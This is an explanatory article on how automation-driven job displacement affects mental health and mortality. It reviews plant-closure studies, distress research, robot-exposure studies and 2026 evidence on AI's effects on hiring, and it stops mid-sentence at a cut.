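# Mental Health Effects of Automation-Driven Job Loss and the Pace of AI Deployment

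## Job displacement, mental health and the speed of automation

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closed, cut staff or automated the work, rather than because the worker quit or was dismissed for misconduct or poor work. Economists, epidemiologists and psychologists have studied its effects on health since the 1930s, and have linked it to depression, overdose, suicide and earlier death. It has drawn new attention because AI can now do many tasks in offices as well as factories, and could spread through many occupations at the same time. Some people therefore argue for pacing, which means choosing or limiting how fast AI replaces labor. Whether the health evidence supports pacing depends on what harms people when jobs disappear.

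Displacement differs from unemployment. The unemployed are people without a job who are looking for one, including new graduates, parents returning to work and people who quit. Many displaced workers are never counted as unemployed, because they find another job within weeks or leave the labor force, for example through disability benefits or early retirement. A country can therefore have a lot of displacement while its unemployment rate stays steady.

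An employer that shrinks by attrition leaves jobs empty when people resign or retire. Nobody loses a job this way, but the employer hires fewer people, and those it would have hired are usually young.

### What researchers measure

The mildest outcome in this literature is distress, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, often the 12-item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12). It asks people how they have felt lately compared with usual, such as whether worry has cost them sleep, whether they can concentrate, and whether they feel useful. Researchers either score each answer from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 36, or score each as 0 or 1 and treat a total of at least about three or four as a sign of a probable disorder. The GHQ-12 is a screening tool and cannot establish a diagnosis. It can also understate distress in studies of long unemployment, because someone who has felt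 wretched for two years may truthfully answer "same as usual".

Medical records give more objective measures of mental health, such as diagnoses of depression, hospital admissions and antidepressant prescriptions, but they only cover people who see a doctor. In the United States many workers lose their health insurance along with their job, so prescriptions could fall in a group whose distress is rising.

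Death records avoid that problem. Some researchers count suicides, overdoses and deaths from alcoholic liver disease, separately or together as "deaths of despair". Others count deaths from all causes, so they don't have to rely on a coroner's judgment about intent and can include deaths from heart disease and other slow effects of stress or poverty. However, a total cannot show which deaths were related to mental health.

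Studies of mortality usually report a change in the death hazard, the chance of dying within a given year for someone alive at its start. Newspapers tend to quote the relative change ("job loss raises the risk of death by half"), which means little without the baseline. Take an invented case. Of 100,000 workers aged 35, suppose 100 die in an ordinary year, and of 100,000 workers aged 60, suppose 1,000 do. If displacement raises the hazard by 50% in both groups, it causes 50 extra deaths among the younger workers and 500 among the older ones. Now suppose that displacement also doubles the rate of one rare cause of death, from 15 to 30 per 100,000. Doubling sounds far worse than a 50% rise, yet it adds only 15 deaths. The general rule for a single year is:

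extra deaths = workers displaced × baseline hazard × (relative hazard − 1)

A relative hazard of 1.5 means the hazard is 50% higher. Calculating the full toll requires adding up this increase over every year it lasts, and much of the disagreement between studies is about how long that is.

### Selection

People who have lost a job are, on average, in worse mental health than people who have not, but part of that gap existed before the job loss. In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 20 are depressed and 20 must be laid off. The managers know nothing about anyone's health, but they look at absences and recent output, and so they pick 10 of the depressed workers and 10 of the other 80. Half of the laid-off group is now depressed, compared with one in eight of those who stayed, although the layoff has not yet made anyone ill. This effect is called selection. People in worse health are more likely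 to lose jobs, so a raw comparison overstates the harm of job loss.

Each kind of study in this field has its own way of dealing with the problem, and none of them removes it entirely.

- Closure studies follow workers whose whole plant shut or shed a large share of its staff, so that managers had little room to pick out the unwell, although the healthiest may have left early.
- Comparisons of places use the fact that a town's old mix of industries, which no individual's health determined, decides how hard robots or imports hit it, but they cannot tell whether the people who died were the people who lost jobs.
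- National trends cover everybody, so nobody is selected in or out, at the cost of mixing job loss with everything else that changed in the same years.
- Worker surveys mostly leave selection in place, since anxious people are more likely to report a fear of losing work, unless researchers question the same people repeatedly and compare each with their own earlier answers.
- Experiments remove selection by assigning people to groups at random, but no one can ethically fire people at random, so experimenters test something smaller, such as a job offer or a piece of news about automation.

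### How many, how fast, and with what support

Arguments about AI and mental health often conflate how many jobs are lost, how quickly they are lost, and what support displaced workers receive. A study of workplace closures can show whether and how much displacement harms the average displaced worker. Multiplying that average by the number of displaced workers gives the total harm, but it does not show that a slower transition would be less harmful.

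Speed could matter in two ways. First, it could change how many workers are displaced. Suppose an industry employs 100,000 people, new technology will eventually let it run with 50,000, and 4% of its workforce leaves voluntarily each year. If the industry takes 17 years to shrink, it can reach 50,000 by attrition alone and displace nobody. If it shrinks in two years, fewer than 8,000 people will have left voluntarily, and it has to displace about 42,000. Both cases eliminate 50,000 jobs, but they differ in what economists call adoption speed, which is how quickly a technology goes from little use to nearly full use, with the end point held fixed.

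Each displacement might also do more harm when many happen together. Forty thousand people looking for similar work in one region in the same year will probably take longer to find it than if their searches were spread over two decades. This added harm is plausible, but far fewer studies test for it than test whether job loss is harmful at all.

A layoff affects a worker with two years of generous unemployment benefits and public health insurance differently than a worker with neither. A government could in principle reduce the harm to mental health by improving this support, which is the main policy alternative to slowing automation.

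Attrition protects people who already have jobs but leaves fewer openings for people who do not have one yet, so some people can still lose out in a slow transition. These would-be workers are harder to find in the data, and the health research on displaced workers does not cover them.

### AI-related job loss in late 2026

So far, researchers have mostly found reduced hiring. The US labor market as a whole looks healthy. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and that employers added 165,000 jobs that month. Goldman Sachs economists think an AI-driven wave of layoffs has yet to arrive and expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027, according to the description of their 2027 outlook in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

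The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could take on each occupation's tasks. It finds no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

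Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% gap comes from hiring. It does not mean that 19% of young people have lost their jobs to AI, and it need not involve any layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the change into hiring and separations (people leaving a job for any reason). They found that separation rates had fallen since 2022 for young workers across occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. As defined above, this looks like attrition rather than displacement.

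It is unclear how much of the decline AI caused. The evidence for AI's role is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the task outright, and do not appear where people mostly use it as an aid. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. However, exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The most serious difficulty is education. In a longer-running sample of firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this gap to about 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points,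 which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers point out that education may itself be the channel for AI's effect, since language models are best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. They call their results descriptive, which seems right.

Evidence from France is similar. *Generative AI*, a French central bank post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Contract terminations were also falling, and firms that reported using AI intensively had total employment similar to that of other firms. Press accounts of the research report a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations (Journal du Net, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*, 2026) and 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year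 for people aged 21 to 29 (Le Monde Informatique, *IA générative*). An Irish government report also places most of the adjustment in hiring and entry (Gizmodo, *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*).

The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not determine whether recent trends reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States.

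The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). That fall is weak evidence that firms are relabeling ordinary layoffs as AI cuts, because more than half of it came from government employers, who had announced enormous cuts in 2025.

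There are better reasons to be cautious about the count. It covers announcements, and CME Group (2026) warns that it does not separate cuts due soon from those further off. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It might do so by displacing workers or largely through attrition. The announced cuts are also small compared with the well over a million layoffs and discharges that US employers make in an ordinary month.

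Companies also have a motive to blame layoffs on AI rather than weak sales, because doing so can make them look modern to investors. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) observes that the first layoffs attributed to AI are concentrated in finance and computing, which are highly exposed to it, but that AI is sometimes a pretext for cuts with other causes.

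Legal filings suggest the opposite. Since 2025, New York has asked employers who file advance notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI is a reason. Giella found that no notice cited it in the following year. Either AI is not driving those layoffs or employers are not disclosing it, and employers have obvious reasons to make bolder claims in a press release than on a government form. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told her that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026 and California's follows in July 2027, so the records may improve. For now, the number of people displaced by AI is unknown, but it is probably well above the zero reported in New York's filings.

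Health researchers therefore lack both a clearly identified group of people who lost their jobs to AI and the several years needed to follow them. Clinicians began publishing proposals about AI and distress in 2026, but no one has yet measured how AI displacement affects rates of depression or death. Most evidence on the psychological toll comes from earlier shocks such as factory closures, import competition, industrial robots and recessions. Those shocks hit manufacturing workers hardest, often in mid-career and in towns with few other employers. Since 2022, prospects have changed most for people in their early twenties looking for office jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that women are on average more exposed to AI than men. Findings about a laid-off machinist of fifty may apply to a laid-off accountant of the same age, but they apply much less readily to a graduate who was never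 hired.

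## Plant closures: following displaced workers over time

Researchers have learned most of what they know about laid-off workers by picking a factory that shut, listing the people who worked there, and checking official records years later to see who has died. Economists call this the closure design. It works best in countries such as Denmark and Finland, where the state gives every resident a personal number and files jobs, hospital stays and deaths under it. The closure design follows the individuals who lost their jobs, whereas county-level studies of car plant closures count deaths across the whole local population.

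### How the closure design works

A typical study has five steps.

1. Find the firms. Researchers search payroll registers for workplaces that closed or lost a large share of their staff, often 30% or more. They discard false closures, where a plant only changed owner or most of the staff moved together to a new workplace.
2. Pick workers with steady jobs. They keep people who had been with the firm for a while before the collapse, since those people probably expected to stay and are unlikely to have quit by coincidence.
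3. Build a comparison group from workers elsewhere with similar ages, earnings and industries, and sometimes similar hospital histories. Some researchers pair each displaced worker with one near-twin. Others keep every comparison worker and give more weight to those who most resemble the displaced.
4. Follow both groups in the registers, sometimes for decades. Nobody drops out by ignoring a questionnaire.
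5. Compare the death hazards of the two groups year by year.

Plant closures reduce selection because managers don't choose who loses their job. If the invented firm from the first section shuts completely, one in five of the people who lose their jobs is depressed, the same share as the year before, rather than half. If the former staff then die sooner than similar workers elsewhere, job loss is the most likely reason.

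Studying plant closures only partly avoids the problem of selection, since the healthiest workers may leave before the end. Partial layoffs are worse, because the employer decides who stays. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, found a possible sign of selection in Denmark. They normally counted every man on the payroll in the November before a closing plant's biggest cut. When they counted only the men who left in the year of that cut, the health effects were slightly larger, and they suspect that the plants may have let their less healthy workers go first.

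Firms that close are also unusual. In *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (2007), an early version of the Pennsylvania study below, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter point out that closures are more common at small firms that pay less and attract different employees. Requiring workers to have held steady jobs further limits who the studies cover. The Pennsylvania sample and the main Danish one contain only men, in Pennsylvania because few women held such stable jobs in the 1970s, and neither includes people looking for their first job.

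### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

Most later researchers compare their estimates with those in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009). Sullivan and von Wachter started from a 5% sample of workers in Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records and kept men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, at a firm with at least 50 workers. This left 21,573 men, on average in their late thirties. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's employment the following year was at least 30% below its earlier peak. By this definition, 7,256 of the men were displaced. They then searched federal death records up to 2006 for all the men in the sample, displaced or not.

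Between 1987 and 1993, 5.2 per 1,000 of the displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 per 1,000 of the other men. After adjusting for age, calendar year, and the level and steadiness of each man's earnings in the 1970s, Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that the displaced men's death rate was 50–100% higher in the years just after the layoff. The effect shrank over the following decade, but after twenty years their death rate was still 10–15% higher.

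The early range is probably too low. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate effects on a logarithmic scale and read the results as percentages, which is accurate for small effects but understates large increases. When converted properly, their estimate for the first year after displacement means that the odds of dying were about 2.3 times as high. That estimate is also imprecise, because few men in their thirties and forties die in any one year.

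Most of the men were still alive when the records ended, but if the long-run increase in their death rate lasts for life, a man who loses his job at 40 can expect to live 1.0 to 1.5 years less. The loss would be about 1.6 years for men displaced at 30 and 1.3 years for those displaced at 55. Men displaced after 60 show almost no long-run rise in their death rate. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest that older workers can fall back on pensions, Social Security and Medicare.

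Their most convincing check for selection compared all the men who had worked at the shrinking firms in 1979, including those the firms kept, with men at stable firms, so managers' choices about whom to lay off could not distort the result. A mass layoff raised a man's chance of displacement by only about 30 percentage points, which diluted the effect, so they divided the result by 0.3. This gave a rise of about 22% over the whole period, compared with 17% from the main method. The division assumes that the layoffs did not harm the men who stayed, which seems reasonable. Managers in Pennsylvania also had less room to choose whom to lay off than they might have elsewhere, because most of the firms were unionized or laid people off by seniority.

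Lower pay is the most likely explanation for the long-run rise in deaths. The displaced men's earnings fell by about 40% at first and were still some 15% lower eleven years later. Across the whole sample, a man who earned 10% less in the 1970s had a death hazard about 5% higher afterwards. Combining the two facts, Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower pay could account for 50–75% of the long-run rise in deaths, and less steady pay for perhaps another fifth. When they added each man's change in earnings to their model, displacement itself no longer predicted death.

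The pay cuts may not have caused the extra deaths. A man who became depressed after the layoff might both earn less and die earlier as a result, and the records contain no diagnoses or causes of death. To address this, Sullivan and von Wachter sorted men into groups whose losses they could predict from facts that predate the layoff, such as a man's industry. Groups with larger pay losses still had larger rises in deaths, though in the samples with little or no work requirement the link was 40–50% weaker than among individuals. They decline to call the link causal, and they warn that Pennsylvania's recession was severe enough that their results may overstate the effect on a typical displaced worker.

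### Denmark

Browning and Heinesen's data included causes of death, hospital admissions and each man's health before the closure, all of which the Pennsylvania records lacked. They followed 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 whose private-sector workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002, and compared them with about 630,000 observations of similar men whose workplaces stayed open. They weighted the comparison group on 56 characteristics, including hospital stays three to five years earlier. The table gives the change in risk for displaced men. "No clear effect" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

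| Outcome | Year of closure | First 4 years | First 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | +84% | +36% | +10% |
| Death from heart and circulatory disease | +139% | +54% | +16% |
| Death from cancer | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Suicide | +331% | +86% | no clear effect |
| Death from alcohol-related disease | +182% | +62% | no clear effect |
| Hospital stay for mental illness | +61% | +31% | +20% |
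| Hospital stay for alcohol-related disease | +70% | +30% | +23% |
| Hospital stay for circulatory disease | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The effect on deaths shrinks over time, but the displaced group's death rate does not later fall below the comparison group's, as it should have if job loss had only hastened the deaths of men who would have died within a few years anyway. The excess in suicides, by contrast, is concentrated in the first three years. The fourfold figure for the year of closure is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 deaths among the displaced.

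Browning and Heinesen also estimate that if 10,000 such men lost their jobs through closures, 137 would die within four years instead of 101. Of the 36 extra deaths, 12 would be from heart attack or stroke, 5 from alcohol-related disease and 5 from suicide. Over the same four years, 26 more men would enter hospital with a mental illness, and over twenty years 99 more would. The increase in suicide, though very large in relative terms, therefore accounts for a small part of the extra deaths, and counting deaths greatly understates the mental illness.

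### Extra deaths among 100,000 displaced workers

The formula from the first section converts the Pennsylvania range into a number of deaths per year. For 100,000 men who lose their jobs at 45, a reasonable baseline is the death rate of the men in Sullivan and von Wachter's comparison group between 1987 and 1993, when they were in their late forties on average. That rate was 367 per 100,000 a year.

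- In the first year, a hazard 50–100% higher means 367 × 0.5 to 367 × 1.0, or about 184 to 367 extra deaths.
- Twenty years later the same men are 65. The comparison group's rate had climbed to 1,027 per 100,000 by 2000–2006, when its members averaged a little over 60. A hazard 10–15% higher now means about 103 to 154 extra deaths a year.

The relative effect has fallen by at least three-quarters, but the number of excess deaths per year has only roughly halved because the baseline death rate has nearly tripled. Replacing 367 with the rate from a current national life table would change the estimate of excess deaths in proportion.

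The later years therefore account for most of the total. Over 1987–2006, the displaced men's mortality hazard was about 15% higher than the comparison group's, whose death rate averaged 632 per 100,000 a year. That implies roughly 95 extra deaths per 100,000 a year, or 1,900 over twenty years, excluding most of the initial spike. Browning and Heinesen's Danish estimate, which includes the spike, is 1,110 per 100,000 over twenty years. The samples differ in age, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Browning and Heinesen's remark that the Pennsylvania effects are about twice as large as theirs.

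### Sweden, the Netherlands, Finland and Brazil

Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie followed workers from every establishment that closed in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. Men's risk of death rose by 44% over the first four years, with no effect found after that. Women's overall death rate did not change, but suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in the short run for both sexes. Browning and Heinesen compared these results with their own and found similar short-term estimates. They attribute part of the remaining difference to the smaller Swedish sample, which makes its estimates for single causes of death, such as heart disease, imprecise.

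In the Netherlands, Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink studied older men with long work histories in *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015). Because some firms may have unhealthy workforces or working conditions to begin with, they adjusted for each firm's death rate over the previous four years. A firm's sudden closure still raised a man's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. They found evidence that stress and changes in lifestyle were responsible.

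The longest follow-up comes from Finland's early-1990s depression, when unemployment passed 20%. Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, tracked 590,823 private-sector workers, 43% of them women, until 2020. About 114,000 of them lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994 in a closure or a layoff of at least half the workforce. Their death hazard was 17% higher over the first decade and 9% higher over thirty years. Deaths from suicide, alcohol, accidents and violence were elevated throughout. Cancer deaths rose only in the longer follow-ups. The rise included lung cancer, which suggests that some people smoked more after losing their jobs. The effect was larger for men than for women, and largest for the youngest workers.

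The Finnish figures also show how much selection can remain. The ten-year increase was 26% before adjustment and 17% after adjusting only for age, sex, education, marriage and children. Matching displaced workers to similar people who kept their jobs reduced the estimates somewhat further. Unlike Browning and Heinesen, Zellers and colleagues did not adjust for health before the layoff, so the true effect could be smaller still.

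*Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2025) extends the evidence to Brazil, a poorer country, and to workers without long careers. It compares workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2006 and 2014 with matched workers at firms without mass layoffs. The typical worker was about 30 and had been in the job for less than a year and a half. Men's deaths rose by 54% in the first year and by 23% on average over the years that followed, and their admissions to public hospitals rose by 33%. Injuries, accidents and assaults accounted for most of the increase. Because young men rarely die, the average rise amounts to only 24 extra deaths a year per 100,000 men. Brazil has universal public care, and loss of private health insurance explained only 3–8% of the extra hospital admissions. Admissions for injuries and other external causes rose most among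 the men with the largest predicted income losses.

These results make it less likely that closure studies find harm only because they look at mid-career men who lost unusually good jobs. The results are less informative about women. Amorim and colleagues found no clear effect on women's deaths, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a 40% fall to a 20% rise. Women of working age die so rarely that even a large study can miss a real effect. This is a serious gap because women are, on average, more exposed to AI than men.

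### Studies that found little or no harm

Browning, Dano and Heinesen (2006) concluded "unequivocally" in *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* that displacement in Denmark did not cause hospitalization for stress-related disease. They used a random 10% sample of Danish men from 1981 to 1999 and checked that it was large enough to detect even quite a small effect. Two of the three later wrote the 2011 study that found an 84% rise in deaths.

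The later of the two studies had far more data, excluded mere downsizing, and kept only men with a strong attachment to work. But the main reason for their different results seems to be what each study counted. The 2006 study counted hospital stays for diseases of the circulation and digestion. In 2011 Browning and Heinesen again found almost no effect on hospital stays for circulatory disease, although deaths from it more than doubled in the year of closure. Many people who die of a heart attack or stroke never reach a hospital, and the hospital data consist mostly of mild, nonfatal cases. Stress may also make heart attacks deadlier in men who would have had them anyway. The null result therefore held up, but it answers a narrower question than whether job loss harms health.

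The best-known American null result is Martin Salm's 2009 study of workers over 50, which found little evidence that losing a job in a business closure harmed mental or physical health. Schaller and Stevens (2014), in *Short-run Effects of Job Loss on Health Conditions, Health Insurance*, offer two explanations. One is that Salm's workers, who averaged 55, may have been close enough to retirement benefits to cope with the loss. The Danish data count against this, because deaths among men aged 50 to 60 rose by 75% in the year of closure and by 40% over four years. In absolute terms, these men had the largest short-term increase in deaths of any age group. Age alone therefore does not protect people, but the explanation may still hold for the United States, which has a different pension system.

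The other explanation, sample size, is more persuasive. Salm observed about 370 displaced workers, each once before the job loss and once after. If 15% of such a group normally report poor mental health, chance alone would typically move that share by about two percentage points, so a true rise of three points could easily go unnoticed.

Schaller and Stevens studied 9,892 job losses between 1996 and 2011, using a US government survey that interviewed each person five times over two years. They compared each person's answers before and after the loss, so lasting differences between people could not bias the results. People who lost jobs reported worse general health, worse mental health, and more depression and anxiety. The researchers found no clear rise in diabetes, arthritis, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, but two years may be too short for chronic illness to develop. The study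 relies on people's own accounts of why they left a job and includes ordinary layoffs, so the results could still be biased if managers chose to lay off workers whose health was already declining.

Results differ between countries, and income seems to explain part of the difference. Danish men lost 13% of their earnings in the year of closure and 8.5% ten years later, much less than the men in Pennsylvania, and the rise in their long-run death hazard was also smaller. But income is a poor explanation for the initial rise in deaths. Deaths among the Danish men rose by 84% in the year of closure, even though most of them found new work immediately. The increase faded faster in Denmark, where the hazard was only 15% above normal by the following year, than in Pennsylvania, where it was still about double two to three years after the layoff.

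The harm from displacement also depends on local conditions, and comparing areas is the closest the closure studies come to testing whether the pace of job loss matters. Browning and Heinesen split their sample by whether local unemployment was above or below 9%. Over four years, displacement raised deaths by 58% in high-unemployment areas, or about 54 extra deaths per 10,000 displaced men, and by 19% elsewhere, or about 20 per 10,000. After twenty years the figures were nearly equal, at about 120 and 117 extra deaths per 10,000. Losing a job in a slack labor market appears to do more harm early on, with little sign that it causes more deaths in the long run.

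The Finnish pattern is harder to interpret. People displaced in 1990 and 1991, just before mass unemployment set in, had the largest increase in deaths, while those displaced in 1994 had no increase. This may be because the early group had to look for work in a collapsing economy, while the later group looked during the recovery. But the kinds of workers who lost their jobs also changed. Those displaced in 1990 were less educated than the workers who kept their jobs, whereas by 1994 there was hardly any difference. Zellers and colleagues adjusted for education, but not for other ways the first people displaced may have differed.

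### Distress and scarring

Death records miss most of the mental suffering that job loss causes, so the largest body of evidence on distress comes from questionnaires. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled more than 300 studies in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009). On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. The gap was wider for men than for women and wider for blue-collar than for white-collar workers. Much of the gap could exist because people with poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs or stay unemployed. But Paul and Moser also found that distress rose in studies that followed the same people into unemployment, including after factory closures.

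A newer meta-analysis, Matteo Picchio and Michele Ubaldi's *Unemployment and Health* (2023), found only a small negative effect on average, which was mainly psychological and closer to zero in studies that dealt with selection more carefully. The two results differ partly because Picchio and Ubaldi included physical health, where short studies such as Schaller and Stevens's also find little effect. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, concludes that unemployment does cause worse mental health and lower life satisfaction, that lost income is only part of the reason, and that the harm grows the longer a person is out of work. People's day-to-day mood often suffers less than their satisfaction with their life as a whole.

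Scarring is harm from unemployment that persists after a person finds work again. Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Peter Sanfey named the effect in a 2001 study of German workers, which found that people who had been unemployed were less satisfied with life even after they had found new jobs. Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel re-examined this finding in *Scarring or Scaring?* (2011) and argued that past unemployment lowers wellbeing mainly because it makes people expect to lose their job again. If they are right, a new job should undo most of the harm only if it is secure.

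The closure studies show that lasting harm is common but do not establish what causes it. In Pennsylvania, displaced men who had earnings in every year from 1980 to 1986 still had a 7–9% higher death hazard over the following two decades, although the estimate is only borderline significant. They had found work again, but usually at lower pay, and the displacement effect disappears once the pay cut is taken into account. In Denmark, displaced men were still entering hospital with mental illness at a 20% higher rate sixteen to twenty years after the closure, but some of them had never gone back to work. Displacement raised the share of men outside the labor force by about five percentage points from the fourth year to the tenth, which Browning and Heinesen suspect was mainly due to early retirement and disability pensions. Separating the lasting effects of job loss itself from those of continuing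 hardship would require regular measures of wellbeing for re-employed people whose pay had fully recovered, which registers do not contain.

There is also some evidence that the harm can lift without a new job. Chan and colleagues report that wellbeing can improve when unemployed people reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. This suggests that the damage isn't permanent, and that at least some of it comes from being out of work when others expect you to have a job.

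### Partners and children

In *Study: Job displacement increases mortality risk*, the Finnish economic research institute VATT reports that displacement substantially raised the risk of death for both displaced workers and their partners, and that both effects lasted through twenty years of follow-up. The effects were largest when the man lost his job. VATT estimates 27 additional deaths over five years for every 10,000 displaced men.

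There is less evidence on children. Amorim and colleagues found that the children of displaced Brazilian men were more likely to go to hospital with injuries and other external causes. In one of their samples the risk nearly doubled, but the absolute increase was about 5 children in 10,000, and the true effect could be close to zero. Schaller and Stevens report that earlier US studies linked displacement to more divorce, fewer births, and worse health and schooling among displaced workers' children. The extra-deaths calculation above counts only the displaced workers' own deaths, so it leaves out any effects on the rest of the household.

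## Robots, import competition and death rates in exposed places

Layoffs at a big plant can also harm people who never worked there, such as the owner of a café that served its staff, school leavers who would have been hired there, and their families. To include these people, economists estimate how hard a new technology or source of imports hit each local economy, then check whether death rates rose more in the places it hit harder.

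### How researchers estimate robot exposure

Nobody counts industrial robots county by county. The International Federation of Robotics, an association of robot suppliers, surveys its members and publishes totals by country and industry. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who studied the effect of robots on American jobs, found a way to turn those totals into local estimates. Most health researchers have copied it, including Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*. For each industry in a place, they multiply two numbers and then add up the results:

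robot exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in an early year × robots added nationally per 1,000 workers in that industry)

The place is usually a commuting zone, a group of neighboring counties that share a labor market.

In a hypothetical country, car makers add 40 robots per 1,000 workers, other manufacturers add 3, and other industries add none. In County A, 8% of jobs are in car making and 10% in other manufacturing, so its exposure is 0.08 × 40 + 0.10 × 3 = 3.5 robots per 1,000 workers. In County B, 1% of jobs are in car making and 20% in other manufacturing, so its exposure is 0.01 × 40 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.0. County B has a larger share of jobs in manufacturing but much less exposure, because most of those jobs are in industries that add few robots.

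Suppose that over the same years the annual death rate of men aged 45 to 54 rises by 30 per 100,000 in County A and by 10 per 100,000 in County B. The rise of 10 represents the factors raising death rates everywhere. County A has 20 more deaths per 100,000 than that and 2.5 more robots per 1,000 workers than County B, which works out to 8 deaths per 100,000 for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. A real study makes this comparison across hundreds of places and adjusts for other differences between them.

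Researchers measure a town's exposure using its job mix from an early year, so that later events there can't affect the measure. Gihleb and colleagues use 1990, before most of the robots arrived. They also worry that American firms might install robots because local workers are sick or hard to find, in which case poor health would be causing the automation. So they predict US adoption from the robots that the same industries installed in nine European countries, reasoning that a German car maker's investment doesn't depend on health in Michigan.

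County death rates include everyone who lives there, and researchers cannot tell from American death records whether the people who died had lost a job. Exposure measures how many robots arrived over the whole period, so a county that got them all in two years has the same exposure as one that got them gradually over fourteen. These estimates therefore don't directly measure how the speed of adoption affects death rates.

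### Robots and deaths in the United States, 1993–2007

The main study of robots and mortality is *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022). It applied the exposure method to the United States between 1993 and 2007, when the country's stock of industrial robots roughly quadrupled. Deaths from all causes rose more among both men and women aged 45 to 54 in places where more robots arrived.

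According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Venkataramani is a fellow, each additional robot per 1,000 workers raised the annual death rate among people aged 45 to 54 by about eight per 100,000 for men and four per 100,000 for women. (Penn LDI writes "factory workers", but the measure is per 1,000 workers of all kinds.) The average place gained 2.03 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Opioid Crisis and Labor Markets*, so the estimate implies about 16 extra deaths a year per 100,000 men in this age group and about 8 per 100,000 women. For comparison, the baseline death rate for Sullivan and von Wachter's Pennsylvania men was 367 per 100,000.

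The extra deaths came from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and cardiovascular disease, and the mix of causes varied with age and sex. A study that counted only deaths of despair would have missed those from homicide and cardiovascular disease.

In an earlier working paper, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien found the largest effects among men aged 30 to 54 in the quarter of counties with the most manufacturing. They calculate that the average increase in robots could explain 12% of the rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007. They also attribute to automation 22% of the rise in applications for one of the two federal disability programs between 2000 and 2007, and 12% of the rise for the other. Most of the extra applicants were turned down, so the number of people on benefits did not grow. Many people in these places apparently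 tried to leave the labor force but could not get the income they needed to do so.

Deaths among displaced workers probably can't account for all the extra deaths. *You have been terminated*, a paper on robots and taxation, cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or 180 to 340 people per 100,000. If middle-aged men lost work at that rate, and all eight extra deaths were among the men who lost it, their death rate would have had to rise by roughly 2,400 to 4,400 per 100,000 a year. The Pennsylvania estimates imply a rise of at most 367 per 100,000 in the first year after a layoff.

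This calculation is crude because the employment figure is net, which leaves out displaced workers who found other jobs, and because robots probably affected middle-aged men more than the average person. Still, the gap is more than sixfold, so either many of the people who died had not lost a job themselves, or the estimate includes the effect of something besides robots.

### Safety nets, labor policy and opioid supply

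O'Brien and colleagues also asked whether the same number of robots did more harm in some states than in others. O'Brien reports these differences:

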